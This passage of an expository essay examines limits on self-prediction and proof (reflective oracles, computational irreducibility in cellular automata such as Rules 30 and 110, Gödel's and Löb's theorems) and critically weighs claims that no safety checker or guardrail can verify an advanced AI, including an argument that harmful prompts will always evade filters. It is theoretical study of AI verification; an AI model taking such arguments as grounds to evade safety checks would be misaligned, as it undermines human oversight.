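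The contrarian agent has no fixed point because its response jumps from one option to the other, but probabilities can remove the jump. Suppose the agent chooses whichever option the forecast rates less likely, and tosses a fair coin if the forecast is even. Then a forecast of 50 per cent is correct, though not very informative.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, extends this idea to programs that predict one another. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Given a program and a probability p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

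Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than a half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the answer were always yes and would always output 1 if it were always no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly a half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

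Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can meet these requirements for all such programs at once. Agents that use it to predict one another and maximise their expected payoffs end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a program can approach one by revising its answers, though it may be unable to detect when an answer has stopped changing.

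### The self-prediction argument against safety checks

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, use the difficulty of self-prediction to argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that no checker works for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the stronger claim that there cannot be a checker even for one particular system, if that system is intelligent enough. By a safety predictor they mean a method for telling whether running a system will lead only to acceptable outcomes. Their argument has two premises:

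1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety predictor exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects how likely it is to cause unacceptable outcomes.

If both are true, no such predictor can exist.

They offer no proof of the first premise, but find it intuitively plausible. The result of deliberating depends on weighing reasons, so they think an agent can't know the result without weighing them. They accept that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner.

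The second premise depends on three claims. A safety predictor would reveal the outcome of the relevant deliberations. A sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. And a safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it checks, since otherwise it might be a general intelligence that needs checking too.

The first premise is much stronger than the theorems support. The contrarian proof rules out only predictions that the agent will defy, and Lloyd's theorem allows a system to foresee many of its decisions with little computation. The premise is also about the whole result of a deliberation, while a safety predictor needs to report only one fact about that result. For example, before Shannon's chess program starts its search, it could predict with certainty that its next move will be legal, provided its list of legal moves is correct, without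 having determined which move it will play.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that the chess program never deliberates about whether to break the rules, while a general intelligence could deliberate about anything, including whether to harm people. That may be true, but the argument then depends on whether a builder can make a capable system that never treats certain actions as options. The limits on self-prediction do not settle that question.

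The word "simpler" is a problem in the second premise, because a program can be short and still take an impractical amount of time to run, like a search through every possible game of chess. An agent might have the full code of its safety predictor and be unable to finish running it before it had to act. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that is computationally demanding without being intelligent, but they dismiss it as purely stipulative. Exhaustive search programs already fit that description, although nobody has shown that one could check the safety of an advanced AI. Another possible response is to build the AI so that it cannot run its own safety predictor or read its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reasonably object that nobody knows how to make a flexible learner that is incapable of learning one particular thing.

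Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument does not apply to safety predictors that give probabilities. The first premise is implausible if we replace certainty with high probability, because people often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. Aaronson (2013) similarly treats the predictability of human decisions as a matter of degree, since being right 51 per cent of the time is very different from being right 99 per cent of the time.

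They remain pessimistic for two reasons. First, they think the stakes are too high for a probabilistic method unless it has a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that has one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. This is a serious demand, but it doesn't depend on self-prediction being hard. Second, they take the good regulator theorem to mean that anything able to control an AI must have the same structure as the AI, and so be about as complex and dangerous. This overstates the theorem. Under the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response depends only on the state of the system, and many different states can require the same response. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room near 20 degrees without containing anything like a copy of the room.

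## Computational irreducibility and what can be predicted without running a process

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems have no shortcut, but its proof constructs those problems for the purpose. The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that most processes that look complicated have no shortcut either, even if nobody designed them to resist prediction. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. His book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) describes an irreducible system as one whose behaviour nobody can predict "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself.

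Suppose a process runs for n steps. Writing n takes only about log₂ n binary digits, so a program given n could in principle compute the outcome in far fewer than n steps. The process is reducible if some program does this for every n. It is irreducible if every program that gets the outcome right needs roughly as many steps as the process does, where even half as many counts as roughly the same.

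### Two rules by hand

Wolfram's main examples are one-dimensional cellular automata. Each has a row of black and white cells and a rule that gives every cell a new colour based on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and the rule must choose black or white for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these *elementary* rules. Each rule is numbered by writing its eight choices as a binary number.

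Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, a cell looks at two things: whether its left neighbour is black, and whether at least one of itself and its right neighbour is black. It becomes black if exactly one of these is true. Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are:

```
    Rule 90          Rule 30

       #                #
      #.#              ###
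     #...#            ##..#
    #.#.#.#          ##.####
   #.......#        ##..#...#
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut because parts of the calculation cancel. After two steps, a cell's colour depends on the cell two places to its left, the cell two places to its right, and its own original colour counted twice. Counting a black cell twice has the same effect as not counting it, so two steps combine the cells two places away in the same way that one step combines the immediate neighbours. By the same argument, four steps combine the cells four places away, eight steps combine the cells eight places away, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps lead from any starting row to row 1,000.

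For a single black starting cell there is also a formula. The cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is black if t + x is even and every power of 2 in the binary form of (t + x)/2 also appears in the binary form of t. For row 1,000 and x = 40, (t + x)/2 is 520, which is 512 + 8. Both numbers are in the sum above, so the cell is black. For x = 42, (t + x)/2 is 521, which is 512 + 8 + 1. The sum above doesn't include 1, so that cell is white.

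No similar shortcut is known for Rule 30. If black is 1 and white is 0, a cell's new colour is the remainder when left + centre + right + (centre × right) is divided by 2. Without the product, this would be Rule 150, which does have a quick formula. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below the starting cell. Does the column ever begin to repeat? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the column's nth cell always take at least about n steps? Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the last question is yes, but has no proof.

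All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, on the amateur project website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. There has been partial progress. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proved that the periods of the repeating patterns along the diagonals grow without limit, but this does not settle how the centre column behaves. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that eventually stays one colour, but not one that repeats a longer pattern.

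### Proofs and conjectures

The strongest proofs are about Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to choose a starting row that makes Rule 110 simulate any given Turing machine, so the rule is universal. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides his proof into two parts. Cook showed that a *cyclic tag system* can simulate a universal Turing machine, and then that Rule 110 can simulate that system. A cyclic tag system repeatedly deletes the first digit of a string of 0s and 1s and, if that digit was 1, adds the next entry from a rotating list to the end of the string.

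People first assumed that this simulation would take exponentially long, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a version that takes only polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the original number of steps. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that they proved that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*. This means that a small amount of computation can turn any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time into a question about the colour of a Rule 110 cell after a given number of steps.

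If a method could predict every run of Rule 110 very quickly by dividing the work among many processors, it could do the same for every polynomial-time problem. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but no one has proved that it isn't. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far in concluding that finding a cell's colour in row N requires simulating every step in sequence. The time hierarchy theorem does rule out a formula as fast as Rule 90's that works for every starting row, because some programs have no shortcut that fast, and Rule 110 can run them without slowing them down too much. A more modest shortcut might still exist, and so might a very good one for some particular starting row.

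The claim that nearly all complicated processes are irreducible has much less support. Wolfram bases it on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He concludes that a predictor generally can't outrun the system it predicts, because it can't be more sophisticated than that system. But equal sophistication does not imply equal speed. Two computers that can run the same programs may take very different amounts of time on the same task if one uses a better method.

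One automaton in Wolfram's book uses the ten digits as colours, and each row is double the number above it. This works as a local rule because a digit receives a carry only if the digit to its right is 5 or more. The pattern looks complicated, but row n is a power of 2, so repeated squaring gives it in about n(log n)³ operations instead of n². Wolfram strongly suspects that such cases are very rare. He may be right, but this one would have looked irreducible to anyone who had not noticed the doubling.

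### Coarse-graining

Physicists rarely want to know what every particle will do. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld therefore asked whether a cellular automaton with no known shortcut might still have a simple rule for its large-scale behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one symbol, using fewer symbols than there are possible blocks. They then looked for a new rule on the symbols that satisfied this condition for every starting row:

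symbols after N steps of the old rule = one step of the new rule applied to the starting symbols

To test a choice of symbols, they ran the old rule for N steps on every pattern of three neighbouring blocks. If two patterns with the same symbols led to different symbols, no new rule could work with that choice, and they had to try another.

Rule 146 is a successful example. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and has exactly one black neighbour, and the resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a symbol, using one symbol for all-black blocks and another for the rest. The symbols then follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

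This is because three black cells in a row can appear only below five black cells in a row, so a black stretch loses one cell from each end at every step. A stretch of 101 black cells will shrink to a single cell in 50 steps, whatever the random-looking cells around it do. A small change elsewhere in the row may spread without limit and completely alter the detailed pattern, but it won't change this forecast. However, the forecast leaves out a great deal. From a random start, long black stretches are rare and soon disappear, after which the coarse description is blank.

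Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that they had failed on these only because they lacked the computing power to search further. With two symbols, there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to label blocks of four cells, but more than four billion ways to label blocks of five. They also argued that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, because a short rule generates the enormous table for large blocks, which is therefore full of regularities. They supported this with numerical experiments but did not prove it.

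Some of the 240 rules are universal or closely related to universal rules, but the coarse description can be nearly worthless. Rule 110, for example, never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. A description that records only where the pattern occurs is perfectly predictable, because it is blank after that row. Israeli and Goldenfeld got a better result with a universal automaton with 14 colours, built by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik had left part of the rule unspecified, and once Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in suitably, a description with four symbols captured three kinds of lasting structure and never changed.

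They also described an automaton in which every cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Although the letters are unpredictable in general, anyone can predict the digits by ignoring the letters. The example is contrived, but it shows that an unpredictable system can have an aspect that is predictable and non-trivial, and a designer could deliberately build a system this way.

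### The exact course of a process and its properties

Irreducibility concerns the exact course of a process. It may still be possible to find out one property of the process, such as whether it ever does a certain thing, without following that course. The same is true of chaotic systems. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues from chaos and undecidability that no algorithmic agent can work out in general how far ahead it can predict, and suggests that absolute guarantees of AI safety may be unattainable. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error ε grows roughly as εe^(λt), where λ measures how quickly nearby paths separate. Predictions therefore stay within a tolerance δ only until about t = (1/λ) log(δ/ε), and halving the error adds only a fixed amount of time. This limits prediction of the path, but other properties can still be predictable. For example, a double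 pendulum is chaotic, but conservation of energy sets a height that its tip can never exceed unless something pushes it.

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram applies irreducibility to AI. He argues that machine learning fits together "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to meet the training objectives, usually without any mechanism a person could understand, and that some of this computation can always "spurt out" in unexpected behaviour. He compares trained networks to trained wild animals and writes, "I don't think one can expect to be sure of anything." He also argues that a program whose behaviour could be fully foreseen would not be worth running, and that it is essentially impossible to completely prove the correctness of a program that does anything computationally significant.

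The last two claims don't distinguish a program's output from its properties. For example, a program can find the prime factors of a number by trying every possible divisor in order. It is easy to prove that this program always gives the right factors, but for a large number nobody can say what those factors are without a lot of computation, so the program is still useful after the proof.

Wolfram accepts much of this elsewhere. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) he wrote that an irreducible system always has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects we can predict with limited effort. The essay on bugs gives the example of a three-colour automaton meant to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. Its pattern looks complicated, and the time it takes to settle varies seemingly at random. But he shows that the boundary of the pattern can never move outwards, and that the activity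 inside can never die out or start repeating before the boundary has removed it. The automaton therefore always finishes with the right answer.

He could reply that the pockets may not include the property we care about, which is the best argument for his pessimism. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the automaton determines which coarse descriptions will work, and the observer can only choose among them. At every scale they examined in Rule 110, they found new patterns that can never appear once the automaton has run for a while. There may be infinitely many such facts, and all of them may be useless to someone with a different question. Some high-level properties are also undecidable, meaning that no method can settle them in every case. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) notes that one such property is whether a certain kind of *glider*, a pattern that travels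 steadily across the row, will ever appear from a given start.

Even a claim about a crude average can be too hard to prove. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion in the centre column of Rule 30, but nobody has proved that the proportion tends to a half. His essay on bugs describes another automaton that seems to double its input. It gave the right answer for every input he tried up to 100,000, but he has no proof that it always will, and others that look much like it eventually go wrong.

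An AI's objective is also a high-level property, and we can't tell from irreducibility alone whether it resembles the automaton with a proof or the one without. A builder can make a proof more likely by keeping the important property in a simple part of the system, as with the digits that follow Rule 128, but training a network does not ensure this. Without a proof, the builder has to rely partly on tests, which give evidence but can miss rare failures. For example, one of Wolfram's small Turing machines correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but returns 72 when given 63.

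## What Gödel's theorems do and do not say about minds

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but only if a proof exists. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers. People have since drawn conclusions from his work about consciousness, free will and, more recently, AI safety, but they usually ignore one of the theorems' conditions.

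### The two theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the modern statement, which puts three conditions on a formal system F:

- A program can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom of F.
- F is consistent.
- F contains some basic arithmetic. Seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough.

The *first incompleteness theorem* is that every such F has a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) The *second incompleteness theorem* is that F cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. The standard proofs of the second theorem require F to include a little more arithmetic.

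A system that fails any one of the three conditions can be complete. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, the system is complete, but no program can recognise its axioms. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is complete but useless. Some theories without enough whole-number arithmetic are also complete. For example, Alfred Tarski showed that a program can settle every question in the standard formal theories of Euclidean geometry and of the real numbers.

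The theorems also don't identify any sentence that is unprovable in every system. We can always add the sentence F can't prove as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will then have its own unprovable sentence.

Gödel built the missing sentence by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so we can give each one a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the relation "p is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code s". For any two particular numbers, F can prove that the relation holds or prove that it doesn't, whichever is correct.

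The next step uses the same trick as the two-line Python program that prints itself. Suppose the formula with code n has a gap in it, and let sub(n) be the code of the formula we get by filling that gap with the number n. Now consider this formula, in which x is the gap:

B(x): no number is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code sub(x).

Let b be the code of B, and let G be the sentence we get by filling the gap in B with b. G means that F has no proof of the formula with code sub(b). That formula is G itself, because sub(b) is the code of B with its gap filled by b. So F proves that G is equivalent to the statement that F has no proof of G.

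Suppose F proves G. Then some number would encode that proof, and F could prove this by calculation. F would therefore prove that it has a proof of G, and so that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. F can't disprove G either, unless it proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. Rosser's version uses a more complicated sentence to avoid this exception.

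The second theorem follows because much of this reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G, which we have just ruled out. John von Neumann noticed this after hearing Gödel announce the first theorem in Königsberg in September 1930. He wrote to Gödel about it that November, but Gödel had already submitted a paper containing the same result.

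### Unprovable sentences and self-knowledge

The biologist Alfred Gierer suggests that a mind may be unable to know itself fully. Gierer (2008), in *Brain, mind and limitations of a scientific theory of human consciousness*, argues that there may be no general procedure for working out every mental state from the physical state of a brain. Mathematics cannot prove its own consistency, and he takes this as a hint that the mind's representations of itself may be among the states that such a procedure would miss.

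He offers this only as an analogy, but it is a poor one because it treats an unprovable sentence as a gap in self-knowledge. F contains a complete description of its own axioms, rules and proofs, and without that description nobody could construct G. F can even prove that G is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, but it cannot prove either one.

Gierer's main argument doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems. He estimates that a computer made of the whole universe could have carried out at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the universe began (10^80 particles with 10^40 operations each). A person's dispositions apply to more possible situations than that, so no computer could test every situation one at a time. This is correct, but it is a limit on exhaustive search, like Shannon's estimate for perfect chess. Gierer accepts that scientists can discover general laws without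 checking every case.

The second theorem is relevant to the related claim that no system can understand itself from the inside, because it concerns what a system can prove about itself. But a proof of Con(F) in F would not be very reassuring, since an inconsistent F would prove every sentence, including Con(F). Anyone who seriously doubted F would want a proof from outside F, which the theorem allows. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, by assuming a stronger form of induction, although sceptics can doubt that assumption too.

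Even if a formal system F cannot prove its own consistency, someone who reasons with F can still have good grounds to think it consistent. Most mathematicians think Peano arithmetic is consistent because its axioms seem obviously true of the whole numbers. That is a good reason, though it is not a proof in Peano arithmetic.

A consistent formal system can also prove false statements about itself. F cannot prove Con(F), so adding the negation of Con(F) to F as an axiom creates no contradiction. The result is a consistent system that proves its own inconsistency.

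### Lucas and Penrose

The most famous use of Gödel's theorem in philosophy is the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) that the theorem proves minds are not machines. A machine that produces arithmetical truths by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not an adequate model of us, because we can do something it can't.

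Adding a machine's Gödel sentence to it only produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas showed that programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because the resulting machine has a Gödel sentence too. He accepted that machines may be better than people in many other ways, and claimed only that no particular machine matches a mind exactly.

Popular accounts often repeat this argument without its main condition, which is that the system is consistent. Azarian writes of the Gödel sentence in *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* that mathematicians "can clearly see that its truth is self-evident". Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and it is still the standard reply. To do better than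 the machine, a human would have to know that the machine is consistent. The logician Torkel Franzén stressed in his 2005 guide to the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem that we usually have no idea whether an arbitrary system is consistent.

Even great logicians can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. In July 1932 Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to it in 1932 would have asserted a falsehood, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence.

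Lucas anticipated this objection. People do contradict themselves, he wrote, but "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies". We withdraw one of the two statements when we notice the contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine could assert anything. He also pointed out that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so people may still argue informally that they are consistent. He thought we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

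These are reasonable things to say about people, but a machine can also withdraw mistakes and accept conclusions on good but inconclusive evidence. Lucas replied that any such machine still follows rules and so has a Gödel sentence. That is true, but we could assert that sentence only if we knew that the conclusions the machine ends up accepting are consistent, and we may be no better able to establish that than the machine is.

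Lucas's argument works best against someone who produces a program and says that it captures everything a competent mathematician could ever prove. This opponent will presumably add that the program proves no falsehoods, since otherwise it would be a poor model of a competent mathematician. Once the opponent has granted the program's consistency in this way, Lucas can assert its Gödel sentence and show that the program has left something out.

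This refutes anyone who claims to have found the right program and know that it is sound, but not someone who claims only that some such program exists. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person could be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas answered that colleagues and computers could help with a very complicated program, but their help would not guarantee that it was consistent.

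Benacerraf's conclusion is probably as close as Gödel's theorems come to supporting Pugh's saying about the brain, though it has little to do with size. A mathematician who was a machine could read their entire program, but could not be mathematically certain both that the program was sound and that it produced everything they could ever prove.

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so if he is consistent, the sentence is true but he cannot assert it. The rest of us can assert it without contradiction, but few would conclude that we have a mental power Lucas lacked.

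The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and offered a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out the new version roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
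3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ captures what I can work out on that assumption, so F′ can prove it. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

This argument is cleverer than Lucas's because it doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine and decide whether it is consistent. Its weak point is step 2. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, we can't conclude anything about machines from the contradiction in step 5.

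Penrose acknowledged that mathematicians make mistakes and applied his argument only to conclusions they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott asked what "unassailable" meant. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and many competent mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. The logician Solomon Feferman also found technical mistakes in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose replied in 1996.

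Penrose's argument also faces a problem with the concept of truth it needs. This concept has to apply to sentences that are themselves about truth, and careless rules for such sentences lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument is invalid in one natural system of rules for truth and provability. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It also presents a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a feature that the paper describes as pathological.

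### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He called it a "mathematically established fact" that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable.

Let K be the set of sentences an idealised human mathematician could prove, with unlimited time and no mistakes. Suppose a machine can produce exactly the sentences in K. These are all true, so the machine is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true but not in K, which means even the ideal mathematician could never prove it. So either no machine can produce exactly the sentences in K, or there are mathematical truths that humans could never prove.

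Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. He thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer, but he didn't think he had proved his view. He hoped it could be proved once someone had resolved the paradoxes about truth. Azarian quotes a version of the disjunction but later calls it "clear" that Gödel was right that the mind is more than a machine, which ignores the other alternative.

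*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) states explicit axioms for truth, formal proof and ideal human proof, from which Gödel's disjunction follows. These axioms seem to include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that they cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) also concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute mechanism.

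The disjunction is also about an idealized mathematician. Real mathematicians make mistakes and prove only finitely many theorems before they die, and a machine could store all of those theorems. Lucas replied that what matters is what a person could do, not what they have done. That may be right in a debate about the nature of mind, but it makes the disjunction nearly irrelevant to whether a particular person can check a particular AI.

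### Three questions about incompleteness and AI

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply incompleteness to AI security, alignment or language models. To judge them, it helps to ask whether the system is a formal system that meets Gödel's conditions, which sentence is unprovable, and whether anyone needs to prove that sentence.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers guardrails, the filters that stop an AI system from acting on forbidden prompts. He argues that for every checker there is a truth about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The checker in the theorem verifies proofs, so it can reasonably count as a formal system, but a real filter only has to sort prompts.

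The problem is that the unprovable sentence in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", rather than the expected "prompt x is harmful". This is Chaitin's theorem about the shortest program that prints a string, applied to prompts. A filter can block a harmful prompt without anyone knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, the theorem applies to a filter that rejects every prompt as much as to any other filter, but no harmful prompt gets through. The same is true of a more useful filter that accepts only 20 fixed questions about a bank's opening hours.

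Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. Such a system has finitely many possible prompts, so a table could in principle label each one correctly. The table would be too large to build, but that is a practical limit rather than incompleteness. Vassilev also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. These tests are much better evidence of weaknesses in current filters than the theorem is.

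Buono (2026) claims in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that no finite system, including any language model, can produce by itself the theorem that states its own limits. Language models don't obviously meet Gödel's conditions, since a model may output a sentence in one conversation and its negation in the next. But the claim fails even for ordinary formal systems. Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, which is a clear statement of its own limits, although it cannot prove this without assuming its consistency.

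Buono argues that a system can't draw conclusions about its rules as a whole because the rules act on terms and not on themselves. But code numbers, which Buono also uses, remove this obstacle by turning facts about the rules into facts about numbers. No program can decide whether any given sentence is derivable in a consistent system with enough arithmetic, though Buono says a program can do this by listing all the derivations. Such a list will eventually confirm that a derivable sentence is derivable, but if a sentence is not derivable, the search may go on forever.

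*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) handles the first question better. It applies incompleteness only when a sufficiently expressive formal theory represents the reasoning part of an AI system. Such a theory will contain some sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove, and so will every larger theory of the same kind. The paper doesn't establish that these sentences matter to users. It measures a system's capability as the probability that the system can solve a task chosen at random from a fixed range. Undecided sentences reduce that probability only if they are among the tasks, and Gödel sentences seldom come up in ordinary work.

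The paper's other main result is that improvements must eventually shrink towards zero as systems grow. A probability can't exceed 1, so if it never falls, its increases must eventually become tiny. This argument doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems. A series of systems that solved 90, 99 and then 99.9 per cent of all tasks would fit the paper's result.

### When the theorems do apply

Incompleteness can matter to someone checking a program. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and continues to grow for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually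 reaches 0, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

Suppose a customer wants a guarantee that a program calculating these sequences will stop for every starting number, and the only available checking tool is a formal system that uses Peano arithmetic. The tool will never find a proof, however long it runs, because the statement is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. It could in principle prove that the program stops for any particular starting number, and with stronger axioms, such as those of set theory, it could prove the general statement too.

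The second theorem can matter in a similar way to an AI that builds a successor. Suppose the AI acts only on what it can prove in F, and the successor will do the same. Before handing over, the AI wants to prove in F that every safety claim provable in F is true. An inconsistent F would prove every statement, including false safety claims, so this guarantee would imply that F is consistent. By the second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the guarantee either.

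## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

In 1955 the logician Martin Hugo Löb proved that a formal system F can prove "if F proves this claim, then the claim is true" only for claims F can prove anyway. So an AI that acts only on proofs in F can't generally replace a guarantee that every safety claim F proves is true with a separate guarantee for each claim.

### Löb's theorem

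Let □A stand for the arithmetical sentence "F proves A". Löb's theorem is:

If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

Löb's theorem applies to the same systems as the second incompleteness theorem, which is its special case where the sentence A is "0 = 1". Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability.

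For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so it also cannot prove the sentence "if Peano arithmetic proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, then every one does". That sentence is true, and it looks much weaker than Goodstein's theorem.

The proof uses three facts about F:

- (a) If F proves a sentence, then F also proves that it proves that sentence.
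- (b) F proves that if it proves A → B and proves A, then it proves B.
- (c) F proves fact (a) about itself, so it proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which we can build the way Gödel built his. F proves that L is equivalent to □L → A, so L roughly means "if F proves this sentence, then A".

Suppose F proves L. Then F proves "if F proves L, then A", and by fact (a) it also proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of A. F can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves A". Now we use the assumption that F proves □A → A, which lets F shorten this to "if F proves L, then A". But that is equivalent to L, so F has just proved L. By fact (a) it proves that it has done so, and A follows. In symbols, F proves each of these lines:

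```
 1.  L → (□L → A)        definition of L
 2.  □L → □(□L → A)      from 1, by (a) and (b)
 3.  □L → (□□L → □A)     from 2, by (b)
 4.  □L → □□L            by (c)
 5.  □L → □A             from 3 and 4
 6.  □A → A              the assumption
 7.  □L → A              from 5 and 6
 8.  L                   from 7 and the definition of L
 9.  □L                  from 8, by (a)
10.  A                   from 7 and 9
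```

### A parent that acts only on proof

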